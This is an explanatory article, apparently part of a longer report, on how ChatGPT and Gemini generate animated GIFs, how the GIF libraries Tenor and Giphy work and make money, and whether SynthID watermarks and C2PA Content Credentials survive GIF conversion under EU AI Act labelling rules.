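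Google's own cost could be well below or above these list prices. A list price normally includes a profit, but companies sometimes sell new services at a loss to attract customers. The price of the video also may not cover the work Gemini has to do to convert it into a GIF and check that the content is allowed.

Generating a GIF as a video is much cheaper than generating every frame as a separate picture. At $0.067 per image, Google's earlier rate for Nano Banana 2, the 72 frames of a three-second GIF would cost $4.82, about 23 times as much as the video. An animation with only 12 pictures would cost $0.80, still nearly four times as much as the video, and the pictures might not match one another.

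## ChatGPT's GIFs: animation from an image model

ChatGPT builds its GIFs from still pictures that an image model generates. OpenAI released this feature with a new version of the model on 4 November 2026, sixteen days before Google announced Gemini's GIFs. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) suggests using the feature to animate a brand mascot or to turn a product photo into "an eye-catching loop". Most of the update concerns ordinary pictures, which the model now generates faster and edits more precisely.

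### GIFs from code

Before November, ChatGPT could not make GIFs in one step with its image model. But it could write code that made them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布Images 2.6* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a report in The Verge. For a bouncing ball, such a program draws the ball at a dozen heights, saves the drawings as frames and sets the delay after each one.

Code handles this kind of motion very well. It can turn a wheel by exactly 5 degrees per frame without changing the wheel's colour or adding a spoke. Animating a photo of a cat is much harder. A program can slide, tilt, stretch or zoom the photo, but it can't convincingly raise the cat's paw, because the photo doesn't show the fur and floor behind it. An image model can invent those missing parts.

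ChatGPT could also have combined the two methods by generating a couple of pictures and writing a program to alternate them. This may be how it made the older GIFs that Oberoi (2026), in *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for*, dismissed as not truly animated. Oberoi described them as two slightly different frames placed side by side to simulate movement. A file that alternates two frames is still an animated GIF under the rules of the format, but it shows only two positions, such as the cat's paw up and then down.

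### The flipbook method

Images 2.6 animates like a flipbook, in which slightly different drawings seem to move when someone flicks through the pages. According to gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (2026), OpenAI says the model keeps a subject recognisable enough from picture to picture for flipbook-style animation. Oberoi concluded from OpenAI's example that ChatGPT appeared to generate several frames and play them in quick succession.

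The difficulty is keeping the frames consistent. If someone sends an image model the request "a tabby dancing in a kitchen" twelve times, it will return twelve different tabbies in twelve different kitchens. Each picture may be good, but the animation will flicker. The system needs a way to keep the cat and the kitchen the same from frame to frame, and OpenAI's flipbook description fits several ways of doing this.

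The model could make each picture by editing the previous one, which keeps neighbouring frames similar but lets small errors build up over the sequence. If it edited the first picture every time instead, errors wouldn't build up, but a stripe on the cat's back might sit slightly too far left in one frame and slightly too far right in the next.

ChatGPT could also draw all the poses in one large picture and have a program cut them apart. The cats would probably match well because the model draws them together, but each would have fewer pixels. On a sheet of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, for example, 16 poses would get 256 by 256 each.

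Both editing methods depend on changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. OpenAI had worked on this in the previous version of the model, released eight weeks earlier. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), it promised that the model would better preserve the subjects of reference photos, change only what the user asked for and keep earlier changes through a series of edits. To animate a cat, a model could make a dozen such edits, with instructions such as "raise the left paw a little and change nothing else".

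OpenAI demonstrated these edits with videos made up of multiple images, which are close to flipbooks. Axultan Alimkulov of Higgsfield AI, one of the early customers it quoted, was most impressed by how much of a picture the model left unchanged when editing. OpenAI selected that praise, so it is weak evidence of quality. But the order of the releases suggests that GIFs grew out of the work on editing.

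### The dancing cat, from request to file

In OpenAI's example, a user asks ChatGPT for a GIF of a dancing cat and gets one back. The request needs no special format but must include the word "GIF", according to Mstimaj's *How to make a GIF in ChatGPT*, a walkthrough on a small teaching site. The prompt "A gingerbread man dancing on a kitchen counter" produces a still picture unless it begins with "a GIF of".

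When the user types the word, four buttons appear below the text box, before the request is sent. They set the number of images, the style, the aspect ratio (the shape of the frame) and the subject. All four are optional. None sets the number of frames or the length of the loop, so a user who wants to control these would have to specify them in the request, which ChatGPT might not follow.

While the user waits, ChatGPT shows a tile of small dots that turn blue and a counter that climbs towards 100. Mstimaj reports that the wait is usually a couple of minutes. ChatGPT then returns a looping GIF with a download link.

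The user can now step through the dance frame by frame, or play it at anything from half to twice the original speed. To save the GIF at a new speed, a program doesn't need any new pictures. It only has to change how long each frame stays on screen, and the file stays the same size. For example, a dance with 12 frames that each stay for 10 hundredths of a second lasts 1.2 seconds. At 2x, each frame stays for 5 hundredths and the dance lasts 0.6 seconds. At 0.5x, each frame stays for 20 hundredths and the dance lasts 2.4 seconds.

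Users can also start from a photo. Oberoi suggests that users upload a picture of themselves and make a set of looping reaction GIFs that show emotions such as happiness, anger and surprise. A photo is a stricter test of consistency than a description because the user knows what the subject looks like and would notice if, for example, their cat's ears were wrong.

A single photo also shows only one side of its subject. Mstimaj suggests a shop listing in which a product slowly turns. If the seller uploads only a picture of the front of a shoe, the model has to invent the heel, which may not match the real one. Uploading pictures from several sides would reduce the guesswork.

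### Correcting a single frame

If the cat has five legs in only one of the twelve frames, the user can select that frame and ask for a correction without changing the rest of the dance. Oberoi reports that ChatGPT's existing editing tools, including a text box for changes and options to resize or remove elements, are still available alongside the new speed control.

This suits an image model because each frame is a still picture, and editing still pictures is something the model already does. A video model generates the frames of a clip together, so a request to change the clip may alter frames that were already right. (Someone with an image editor could still repair one frame of a Gemini GIF by hand, since the downloaded file also stores its frames separately.)

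If each of 12 frames had a 5% chance of a visible mistake, independently of the others, all 12 would be right about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). A user who started again after each bad GIF would need about 22 pictures on average to get a clean one (12/0.54), while a user who replaced only the bad frames would need fewer than 13 (12/0.95). The 5% is invented, and real mistakes are probably not independent, because a model that gets one difficult pose wrong will often get the next one wrong too, but replacing single frames would still need fewer pictures.

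If the user wants to give the cat a hat, it makes more sense to ask for a new version of the whole GIF than to edit a single frame. The hat has to appear in all 12 frames, at the right angle for each tilt of the head, and it would flash on and off if only one frame were edited. Even a small repair to one frame can cause a flicker, because the corrected frame may come back with slightly warmer light than its neighbours. The flicker is easier to notice when playing the loop than when stepping through the frames.

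### Few frames and choppy motion

Oberoi, 凤凰网 and Mstimaj don't give the number of frames in a ChatGPT GIF, its length or its pixel dimensions. The waiting time allows a guess at the number of frames. OpenAI says that Flare, the faster of two Images 2.6 models for developers, can generate a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. At that speed, ChatGPT could make 20 pictures one after another in a two-minute wait, while the 72 frames of a three-second video would take more than seven minutes. A GIF could have more than 20 frames, because ChatGPT may generate several pictures at once or all of them on one sheet. But each extra picture normally takes time and computing, so OpenAI has a reason to use few.

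Having few frames makes motion choppier. Suppose the cat raises and lowers its paw once per second at a steady speed, and the paw moves 120 pixels each way. In a loop of three seconds, the result depends on the number of frames as follows:

| Frames in three seconds | Frame rate | Paw movement between frames | Size before compression, at 480 by 270 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 24 fps | 10 pixels | 9.3 MB |
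| 36 | 12 fps | 20 pixels | 4.7 MB |
| 12 | 4 fps | 60 pixels | 1.6 MB |
| 6 | 2 fps | 120 pixels | 0.8 MB |

With 12 frames, the paw has only one position between the bottom and the top. With six, the cat switches between two poses, much like the older GIFs that Oberoi described. With three, every frame would show the paw at the same height.

The speed control can't add the missing positions. At 0.5x, the 12-frame version shows two frames per second, so the same 60-pixel jumps are further apart in time and easier to see. At 2x, it looks smoother, but the cat dances twice as fast.

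If the motion repeats, a better solution is to include it once and loop the GIF. The cat makes the same movement three times in three seconds, so twelve frames can show one repetition in one second. That gives 12 fps and jumps of 20 pixels, and three loops show the same dance as the 36-frame version. Animators have long saved work this way by drawing one cycle of a walk and repeating it. The method suits dancing, waving and nodding, but not a scene where a cat walks in, jumps on a table and knocks over a glass, because every moment of that scene needs its own picture.

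Animation can look good at twelve pictures per second. Hand-drawn films often run at 24 fps but show each drawing for two frames, and viewers accept the slightly jerky movement as part of the style, along with outlines that wobble a little because an artist has redrawn them each time. In a GIF that looks like a photograph, the same wobble makes fur crawl and walls shimmer. A GIF assembled from an image model's pictures is therefore more likely to look good with a cartoon cat than with a realistic one.

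Large movements between frames make it easier to hide the loop's restart. A 60-pixel jump from the last frame to the first stands out if the paw otherwise moves 10 pixels per frame, but not if it moves 60 pixels every time.

### What early tests involved

TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here*, published the day after the release, describes a test with a photo of the writer's cat, Chester. The writer's fairly simple prompt asked for a Halloween theme, so the model had to animate the picture and change its style while keeping Chester recognisable.

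TechRadar considered the update small, with GIFs and a persistent reference image as its only new features. Users upload the reference image once and can then use it for many edits. The writer found GIFs more immediately interesting but thought the reference image could prove more useful in the long run. The two may also work well together, since someone making ten reaction GIFs of the same cat could use one reference image for all of them, which should help the cat look the same in each.

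Mstimaj recorded its walkthrough on 28 November, more than three weeks after the release. A plain one-sentence prompt produced a Santa dancing in front of a fireplace, and the site judged a result with the default settings to be "fine". It also found that ChatGPT's process varied. In one run, ChatGPT made a still picture and then converted it into a loop, explaining each step. In another, on the same morning, it returned a finished GIF without commentary.

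The first of those runs looks a lot like the old method, in which ChatGPT wrote code to animate a picture. Mstimaj doesn't draw that conclusion, and the steps could have another explanation. But if ChatGPT still uses code sometimes, two users with the same request could get very different GIFs, one with a dancing Santa and the other with a picture of Santa that sways from side to side. If stepping through the frames shows that Santa's arms and legs never move relative to his body, a program has probably just moved one picture around. Asking ChatGPT to draw a new pose for each frame might then give a better result.

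Neither test measured how often a GIF comes out well, which would take many requests and a count of the failures. A comparison of ChatGPT with Gemini would also need a fair mix of subjects, because testing only one kind could easily favor the wrong tool. A waving cartoon character needs few frames and suits a flipbook, while breaking waves or a crowd need many small movements in every frame and should suit a video model.

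### Access and OpenAI's figures

OpenAI began rolling out Images 2.6 on 4 November to all users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, on web, desktop and mobile. TechRadar confirmed that this includes free users. Oberoi wrote on the day of the announcement that the GIF feature was "not out yet", but this probably reflects the gradual rollout, since TechRadar was trying it a day later.

Developers get Images 2.6 as two models, Flare for speed and Sunburst for higher quality. OpenAI lists GIF creation among the new features "across ChatGPT, Codex, and the API" (its service for developers). It is unclear from this wording whether developers can request a finished GIF or only the still images to build one from.

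OpenAI says that Images 2.6 generates images "50% faster than before", which is ambiguous. If the model makes 50% more pictures in the same time, a picture that took 30 seconds now takes 20. If it needs 50% less time, the picture takes 15. For Images 2.5, OpenAI more clearly claimed "up to 50%" lower latency, or waiting time, than Images 2.0. Under either reading of the 2.6 claim, the gain matters more for GIFs than for single pictures. Saving 10 seconds on each of 12 frames, made one after another, shortens the wait by two minutes.

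OpenAI says people now create 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT, Codex and the API, a third more than the 3 billion a week it reported in September. The total covers images of every kind and does not measure how popular GIFs are. ChatGPT had only just begun to make GIFs in this way when OpenAI published the figure. Oberoi expects GIFs to push the total higher. The size of the increase will depend partly on whether a 12-frame GIF counts as one image or twelve.

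## Earlier ways to get a GIF: searchable libraries and Google's 2024 generator

Before ChatGPT and Gemini could generate GIFs, people usually got them from the libraries Giphy and Tenor. McNeal told readers that with Gemini they no longer need either. Google's promise that users won't have to search for GIFs is slightly odd, because Google has owned Tenor since 2018.

### From a typed word to a clip

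Clips in a GIF library have tags, words that help people find them. Anyone with a Google account can upload a clip to Tenor and tag it, according to Google's help page *Account Management*. Approval can take up to 48 hours, and users may upload only what they own or have permission to post. Much of the library comes from users, but film studios, streaming services and YouTube creators also supply GIFs, according to Google's *GIF-ing you a way to say LOL, haha or jajaja* (2019).

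People can search these libraries on the web, but searching inside a messaging app is more convenient because they don't have to leave the conversation. The app gets its results through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request data from another's. Outside apps could use Tenor's API until the end of June 2026. Google's *Quickstart* for developers shows how it worked, using a search for "excited" as the example.

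The app sent the word to Tenor, along with a key that identified the app, and asked for the top eight results. Tenor returned web addresses for several sizes of each GIF. The app first loaded small previews (220 by 164 pixels in Google's sample code) and fetched the larger version (498 by 372) only for the GIF the user picked. This saved data, since a preview has about a fifth as many pixels.

The app could then report which GIF the user had shared and what they had searched for. Tenor used these reports to improve its ranking, so a GIF that many people shared after searching for "excited" could rank higher in later searches for that word. According to Google's *Endpoints*, apps could also request featured GIFs, which Tenor updated throughout the day, for users who had no particular search in mind. A content filter was available but off by default.

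Many of the files these searches return are not strictly GIFs. *Tenor*, a page by the website preservation group Archive Team, lists more than a dozen versions of a clip that Tenor can serve, including GIFs in four sizes and several MP4 and WebM videos.

### How the libraries make money

Google gave developers Tenor API keys for free. When Google bought Tenor, chief executive David McIntosh wrote that the deal would benefit the company's "users, API partners, content partners, and advertisers", as quoted in Notebookcheck's *Google acquires GIF search engine Tenor*.

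Brands advertise on Giphy by making GIFs that fit common searches, such as "cheers" or "Friday feeling", and paying for a more prominent place in the results, according to InternetRetailing's *GIPHY adds Koddi machinery to enhance shareable GIFs-as-commerce-media offering*. Giphy also sells places in its feed of trending GIFs and makes custom GIFs for brands. If a brewery pays for "cheers", for example, a user may choose its GIF of clinking bottles and send it to a friend, who receives the advertisement as a personal message.

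This business depends on people searching. Someone who generates a pair of clinking glasses in Gemini never sees the brewery's GIF, so if many people switched to generated GIFs, Giphy would lose advertising as well as visitors.

### Tenor after 2018

*Making it easier to find and share GIFs with Google* (Edwards, 2018) announced Google's purchase of Tenor on 27 March 2018. People were already searching Google Images for GIFs millions of times a day, and Google wanted Tenor's library and search technology for its own products. Tenor kept its name and continued to supply GIFs to other companies' apps for eight more years.

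Google stopped issuing new Tenor API keys on 13 January 2026, according to Archive Team. The API closed on 30 June. *Google pulls the plug on Tenor API, killing GIF pickers* (Schoon, 2026) quotes a notice in which Google described the closure as part of an effort to "focus resources on enhancing our core products". Google also ended its agreements with outside companies for using the API and distributing advertisements.

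According to Google's notice, users can still find Tenor's GIFs on Tenor.com, in Tenor's own keyboard app and in Google products such as Gboard (Google's phone keyboard), Google Chat and Google Messages. Archive Team classes the website as "endangered", but that is the group's own judgement, not an announcement by Google.

Schoon lists X, Discord, WhatsApp and Bluesky among the services affected. X's move to another supplier emptied its users' lists of recently used GIFs and may have left them with fewer GIFs to choose from. The Italian article *WhatsApp dice addio a Tenor* reports that WhatsApp switched to Giphy.

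Google launched its GIF generator less than five months after closing the API. The evidence that Google shut out other apps to push people towards Gemini is weak. It stopped issuing keys in January, four months before it presented the first Omni model, and it kept Tenor's search in the products where its users would be most likely to notice an alternative to Gemini's GIFs.

### Giphy's owners and its reach

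Giphy dates from 2013. Meta, the owner of Facebook, later bought it, but the UK's competition authority opposed the purchase, and the stock-image company Shutterstock acquired Giphy in 2023. Meta remains an important partner. On 19 May 2026, the two companies extended an agreement under which Giphy supplies GIFs and stickers to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to BriefGlance's *GIPHY Extends Meta Integration Deal, Bolstering Visual Communication*. (That was before WhatsApp dropped Tenor, so WhatsApp may have been using both libraries.)

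Getty Images planned a $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock, which owns Giphy, but abandoned it around 1 July 2026 after a regulatory obstacle in the UK (Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*).

The companies' own figures give a rough idea of how many people use the libraries. TechYes' *Shutterstock giphy meta cma uk antitrust* includes the numbers Shutterstock published for Giphy when it announced the purchase, and Shutterstock's *GIPHY Extends Multi-Year Integration Partnership with Meta* has newer ones. Tenor's figure, from Google's developer guide, is undated.

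| Library | Date of figure | Daily users | GIFs and other items shown per day | Searches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giphy | May 2023 | 1.7 billion | 15 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Giphy | May 2026 | More than 1 billion | More than 10 billion | Not given |
| Tenor | Undated | Not given | Not given | More than 300 million |

The figures don't establish that Giphy lost daily users, despite an apparent drop of about 40% in three years. "More than 1 billion" is a minimum, and Shutterstock may have changed how it counts.

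They also don't show how many GIFs people send. In 2023, Giphy displayed between 11 and 12 items for every search. Some came from the trending feed and other places, but many must have been previews that users scrolled past to reach the one they wanted.

### Does generating replace searching?

Whether a generated GIF can replace one from a library depends on what the GIF is for. PC Gamer's *Google kills yet another API, shutting out all non-Google platforms* (2026) includes an example that would be hard to replace. Its writer reacts to good news about games with a clip of The Arm, a character in the television series *Twin Peaks*, rubbing his hands together. A friend who knows the series understands the gesture and also remembers the strange scene it came from. Gemini could generate a man in a red suit rubbing his hands, but the GIF would lack that connection to the series.

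Libraries also help create references of this kind. If millions of people send the same clip, it becomes familiar even to those who have never watched the film. A newly generated GIF starts without that familiarity but can gain it, because Tenor accepts uploads. Someone who makes a raccoon GIF in Gemini and has the right to post it can add it to Tenor's library with the tag "congratulations", so that strangers can find it by searching.

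The generator is better than a library for private jokes. A library is unlikely to contain a raccoon throwing confetti from the window of a small green car, and even less likely to contain the sender's own cat in a driving instructor's cap. The recipient already knows about the test, the car or the cat, so they don't need to recognise a famous scene, and the GIF doesn't need to mean anything to anyone else.

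A simple message such as "well done" falls between these two cases. Either kind of GIF will do, so people probably choose whichever is more convenient. In a library, the user types one word and picks from several finished clips. To generate a GIF, the user has to come up with an idea, or at least choose a template, and then wait. Mstimaj usually waited a couple of minutes for a ChatGPT GIF, which is a long time in a chat. Google has not published a waiting time for Gemini.

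Generating a GIF is also far more expensive than searching for one. A library can store a clip once and send it out millions of times, while a generator has to compute each new clip. At the lowest price Google charges developers, a three-second clip costs about $0.07. If each of Tenor's 300 million daily searches became a request for one such clip, the total at that price would be $21 million a day, or nearly $8 billion a year. Google's own costs may be lower, and many searches don't lead to a GIF being sent. Still, Google probably doesn't want to run a video model for every simple reaction.

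### Why people send GIFs, and whether they are changing their habits

How far generation can replace search depends partly on how often people care where a clip comes from. A new clip can work for people who mostly want to show a feeling, but usually not for those who enjoy sharing a scene that both sides know.

The available evidence weakly suggests that people use GIFs mainly to express feelings. BriefGlance reports that in a survey Giphy commissioned from the research company Censuswide, people preferred visuals to text for expressing emotion. Giphy has a commercial interest in that result. The finding also compares visuals only with text, so it doesn't show whether people would accept an unfamiliar picture in place of a familiar one.

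The example searches that companies give are mostly for feelings and occasions, such as "surprised" and "good morning" at Google and "congratulations" and "hungry" at Giphy. A person who types "surprised" hasn't asked for a particular film, but they may still pick the one face in the results that they recognise. The search term alone doesn't show whether they did. Tenor's reports of which clip people shared for which word could show this if somebody sorted the clips into famous scenes and anonymous ones.

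PC Gamer's writer has also heard that young people find reaction GIFs "cringe". If this hearsay is true, it is bad for GIF generators as well as libraries.

The usage figures above are too old to show whether people have shifted from libraries to generators. The newest is from May 2026, before ChatGPT's flipbook-style GIFs arrived in November. Google reported in 2019 that interest in GIF searches on Google Images had nearly tripled in five years, but that figure is also much too old.

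Future figures from the libraries will also need careful interpretation. Because WhatsApp moved from Tenor to Giphy in the summer of 2026, Giphy's searches could rise even if people searched less overall, and Tenor's could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Messaging apps could measure the change better by comparing how many GIFs users pick from the search box with how many they paste or upload, before and after November. Uploads would include old favourites saved on a phone as well as new GIFs from Gemini, but a sudden jump would be hard to explain without the new ones.

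### Google's text-to-live images of 2024

Google offered a way to generate GIFs before it added one to Gemini. On 9 April 2024, at its Cloud Next conference, it introduced "text-to-live" images, short animations made from a written prompt. The feature was part of Imagen 2.0, a family of image models on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building AI applications. In *Google Cloud announces updates to Gemini, Imagen, Gemma and MLOps*, Vahdat (2024) presented it as a way for marketing and creative teams to make "animated images such as GIFs".

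The animations lasted four seconds and ran at 24 frames per second, with a resolution of 360 by 640 pixels. Google described these as initial specifications and planned to improve them. Stored as a GIF at one byte per pixel, the 96 frames of such a clip would take up 22 MB before compression, more than twice as much as the three-second example of 480 by 270 pixels.

According to Vahdat, the model was good at nature, food and animals, and could vary camera angles and movements while keeping the sequence consistent. A restaurant chain could presumably have used it to make a GIF of steam rising from a bowl of soup. The model was less suited to reaction GIFs, which usually need an expressive face. Vahdat did not explain whether it generated the frames together, as a video model does, or one after another.

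Google built safety filters and digital watermarks into the tool. Customers could use SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to check whether a still or live image came from an Imagen model.

Android Authority's *Google's AI image generator can now make GIFs, but there's a catch* noted that only businesses could use the GIF feature, while consumers could use Imagen 2 for still pictures in Gemini and other Google products. Even businesses had only a preview, which let them test the feature before its full release. Vahdat named Shutterstock, which by then owned Giphy, among the companies using Imagen 2.0, though for images in general and not specifically for animations.

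It is unclear whether Google formally withdrew text-to-live images or never took them beyond the preview. At a later Cloud Next, Google's *New video, image, speech and music generative AI tools* presented new video editing and camera controls for another model, Veo 2, and better image generation and inpainting (filling in or replacing part of a picture) for Imagen 3. Google had apparently moved its work on moving pictures from Imagen to Veo, which Omni later replaced in the Gemini app.

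## Marking GIFs as AI-made and limiting what they may show

Google's 2024 generator for businesses put an invisible watermark in its animations. Google DeepMind promises that content made with Omni in the Gemini app will carry both SynthID, a signal hidden in the picture, and C2PA Content Credentials, signed information attached to the file. The launch post that McNeal quotes mentions neither. Both are hard to keep in a GIF because converting a video to GIF discards most of its colours, and messaging services often turn the GIF back into a video.

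### How SynthID hides a signal

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After a model has finished a picture, the encoder slightly changes its pixels. The decoder later checks a file for those changes and gives it a score, and the file counts as marked if the score is above a set threshold. The decoder doesn't need the original picture or the prompt.

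Google trains the two networks together. If *x* is a picture, *f* the encoder and *g* the decoder, the training looks for the pair that minimises the average of

ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a random everyday alteration, such as compression or cropping, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The left-hand term penalises the decoder for missing the mark in an altered picture, and the right-hand term for finding a mark where there is none. The function *d* measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference that Google allows. A larger ε would make the mark easier for the decoder to detect but also more visible.

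To check that people can't see the mark, team members view the original and marked pictures side by side and try to pick out the marked one. The target is for them to be right 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. Outside raters see only one version and look for flaws. The mark passes if they don't find significantly more flaws in marked pictures than in unmarked ones.

Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use one system for all its models. SynthID marks each frame of a video separately, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). A three-second clip at 24 fps would therefore have 72 marked frames. *AI生成コンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector（synthid.com）」一般公開* (石井, 2026) reports that Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023.

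### What Content Credentials record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that maintains a standard for recording where a file came from. A record made under this standard, called a Content Credential, can list the tools that made and edited a picture and show whether any used AI. The company that writes the record signs it cryptographically so that nobody else can alter it unnoticed. The record also contains a fingerprint of the file's contents, which ties it to that file.

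Cameras can also write Content Credentials, so a picture that has them isn't necessarily AI-made, and the reader has to look at what they contain. For a file from Gemini, the checker in the Gemini app would show "Info by Google LLC" and a summary of the editing history, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

A credential can therefore hold much more information than SynthID, but it is also much easier to lose. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips this kind of information by accident. For example, it is lost when a program saves only the pixels.

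A GIF file can carry Content Credentials. The C2PA specification puts them in an application extension, the same type of block that Netscape used to make GIFs loop. A program that doesn't recognise the block skips it and plays the animation as usual.

### One GIF on its way to a group chat

Suppose a user asks Gemini for the raccoon with the confetti to post in a Telegram group chat. Omni generates a video, and Google's systems presumably then add SynthID to the frames. If they also attach a Content Credential, its fingerprint matches the video file.

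Next, a converter reduces every frame to 256 colours. If those colours were spread evenly over the 16.8 million possible shades, each would stand for about 65,500 shades, or a cube 40 brightness levels wide in red, green and blue. If a watermark then made every pixel one level redder, about 39 in 40 pixels would still get the same palette colour, and the change would disappear. The rest, about 3,200 pixels in a 480 by 270 frame, would be close enough to a boundary to switch to the next colour.

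That may be enough, since the decoder examines the whole frame and can combine many faint signals. Google has not published SynthID's pattern, so the one-level change is only an illustration. Real palettes also place their colours closer together where the picture needs them, which preserves more of the small differences. Dithering adds noise to individual pixels but roughly preserves the average brightness of an area, so a broad pattern is more likely to survive than a fine one.

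Google could instead add SynthID after the conversion, but this seems less likely because the encoder could then change a pixel only to one of the palette's 256 colours. These coarse changes would be hard to hide.

The conversion is a bigger problem for the Content Credential, because the GIF is a new file and doesn't match the video's fingerprint. Google would have to write a new credential for the GIF, sign it and put it in the extension block. Google controls both the model and the converter, so it could easily do this, but it has not confirmed that it does.

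What happens after that depends on how the GIF leaves Gemini:

| Step | SynthID | Content Credential |
|---|---|---|
| The user downloads the .gif file | Unchanged | Unchanged, if the file has one |
| The user copies and pastes the GIF | Probably unchanged if the animation arrives whole | May disappear if the app passes on only the pixels |
| The service re-encodes the GIF as video | Weaker | Lost, unless the service writes a new one |
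| A recipient records the screen | Weaker again | Lost |

Telegram re-encodes GIFs as video, so the copy in the group chat has been converted twice, and only SynthID has a realistic chance of surviving both conversions. Copying the old credential into the new file wouldn't help, because the fingerprint would no longer match. Google says Gemini can reject a credential if the file was changed without a matching update to its C2PA data.

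Gemini can also put a visible watermark on AI-made content, which would survive all these steps. Users can now switch it off, but the hidden marks remain, according to TechRadar's *You can now turn off visible watermarks for AI-made content in Gemini*. It is unclear whether GIFs get a visible watermark.

### How robust the watermark is

The main published test compares SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, with other watermarks added after generation. The researchers set each detector to flag no more than about one unmarked image in 1,000. They altered marked images in ordinary ways and counted how many the detectors still recognised. Under the worst-case alterations, SynthID-O recognised 99.72% and the next best method 83.37%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

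This is a strong result, but it comes from Google and covers only still images and the partner version, so it doesn't give a success rate for Gemini's GIFs. Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID to withstand compression and quantization (reducing the number of values a picture can use). A GIF's 256-colour palette is a harsh form of quantization. They aimed for SynthID to survive one random alteration of reasonable strength, but a GIF in a Telegram chat has gone through at least two in a row.

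The same researchers also found that logos with a few uniform colours, pixel art, sparse drawings and slow gradients are difficult to mark. Such pictures have few places to hide a change, and Google could choose to leave some of them unmarked. Google gives "Not enough details to watermark" as a reason for an unclear result. Flat cartoons with a caption on a plain background also have little detail, and they are popular as GIFs because they look good in 256 colours and compress well. A more detailed picture, such as a furry raccoon on a busy street, should be easier to mark.

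An animation gives the detector more evidence than a single picture, since the mark may survive in some frames even if it fades in others. But accepting a match in any one frame would raise the false alarm rate. If each of 72 unmarked frames had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 7% (1 − 0.999⁷²). The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames are so alike, but the detector would still need to combine evidence from several frames or use a stricter threshold.

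Even a low rate of false alarms matters when few files are marked. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 GIFs contain SynthID, and the detector performs as well as it did in Google's test. It would find practically all 10 and wrongly flag one of the other 990, so about one alarm in 11 would be false. If half the GIFs were marked, a negligible share of the alarms would be false.

### Can people check a GIF?

Google has not specifically confirmed either mark for .gif files. Google DeepMind promises both for "content created or edited with Omni" in the Gemini app, which on a plain reading includes GIFs. On its Omni product page, it promises SynthID more narrowly, for "all videos generated in the Gemini app", and Google might not count a GIF as a video even though a video model makes it. The broader promise makes SynthID likely and Content Credentials plausible, but someone would have to inspect downloaded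 files to be sure.

It is also unknown whether the checker in the Gemini app accepts GIFs, because Google doesn't list the accepted formats. Google limits uploads to one file of up to 100 MB at a time, and videos to less than 90 seconds. A three-second GIF would easily meet both limits. Users can check roughly ten images and ten videos in any 24 hours. The app can read Content Credentials on the web and on Android, with iOS to follow.

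The SynthID Detector, a separate website, accepts GIFs. It began in 2025 as a test for journalists and researchers, and Google opened it to everyone in October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a standalone platform for content from Google's own AI and that of its partners. Rijo counts 20 accepted file formats, with GIF among the 11 for images. Users must sign in, and the terms forbid bulk checks by software. The site deletes uploads after giving a result but keeps a fingerprint of each for 24 hours.

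The Detector reports whether it found a mark in an image or video, and for video it also shows which segments contain one. The site treats an animated GIF as an image, so it is unclear how many frames the Detector checks. The same raccoon animation saved from Telegram as an MP4 would count as a video, so the two copies could get different results.

A positive result is fairly good evidence that Google or one of its partners made or edited the GIF. The partners are OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Gemini's checker recognises only Google's content, so a GIF made with ChatGPT should be checked with the Detector instead.

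Google gives conflicting advice on negative results. Its help page for the Gemini checker says that if a picture has no SynthID, Google AI didn't make it. But the same page also says that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations, and Rijo reports that the Detector's FAQ warns that a negative result doesn't rule out AI. The FAQ is right, because a GIF from Gemini could test negative after two conversions, and an AI-made GIF from a company that doesn't use SynthID should always test negative.

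### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide AI systems and for those who use them to publish deepfakes. Providers must mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form so that others can detect their origin. The marks must be as effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as is technically feasible, given the cost and the type of content.

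For Gemini, the obvious reading is that Google must mark the GIF itself, since that is what the user receives. A marked video that stays on Google's servers wouldn't help anyone identify the GIF. The phrase "technically feasible" gives Google some room if the palette destroys the watermark in certain pictures, but less room to leave out a Content Credential, because the format can hold one. The Act doesn't prescribe either technology. In the first draft of a voluntary code of practice, published in December 2025, the European Commission asked providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark because it considered no single method sufficient.

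The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This excludes a GIF of a raccoon throwing confetti but could include a realistic one of a mayor falling asleep in a meeting. If it did, a company or newspaper that published the mayor GIF would have to disclose clearly that AI had made it. An invisible watermark isn't enough, because people must be told when they first see the GIF.

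Publishers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works have a lighter duty. They must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, perhaps in the text next to the GIF. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't have this duty, so someone who sends a fake GIF of the mayor to a few friends is outside the rule, although other laws may still apply.

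Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed on an amendment that gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market by August. Google released Omni 1.2 Flash in November, so it may not have qualified for the extra time. Both dates have now passed, so the extension no longer matters. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

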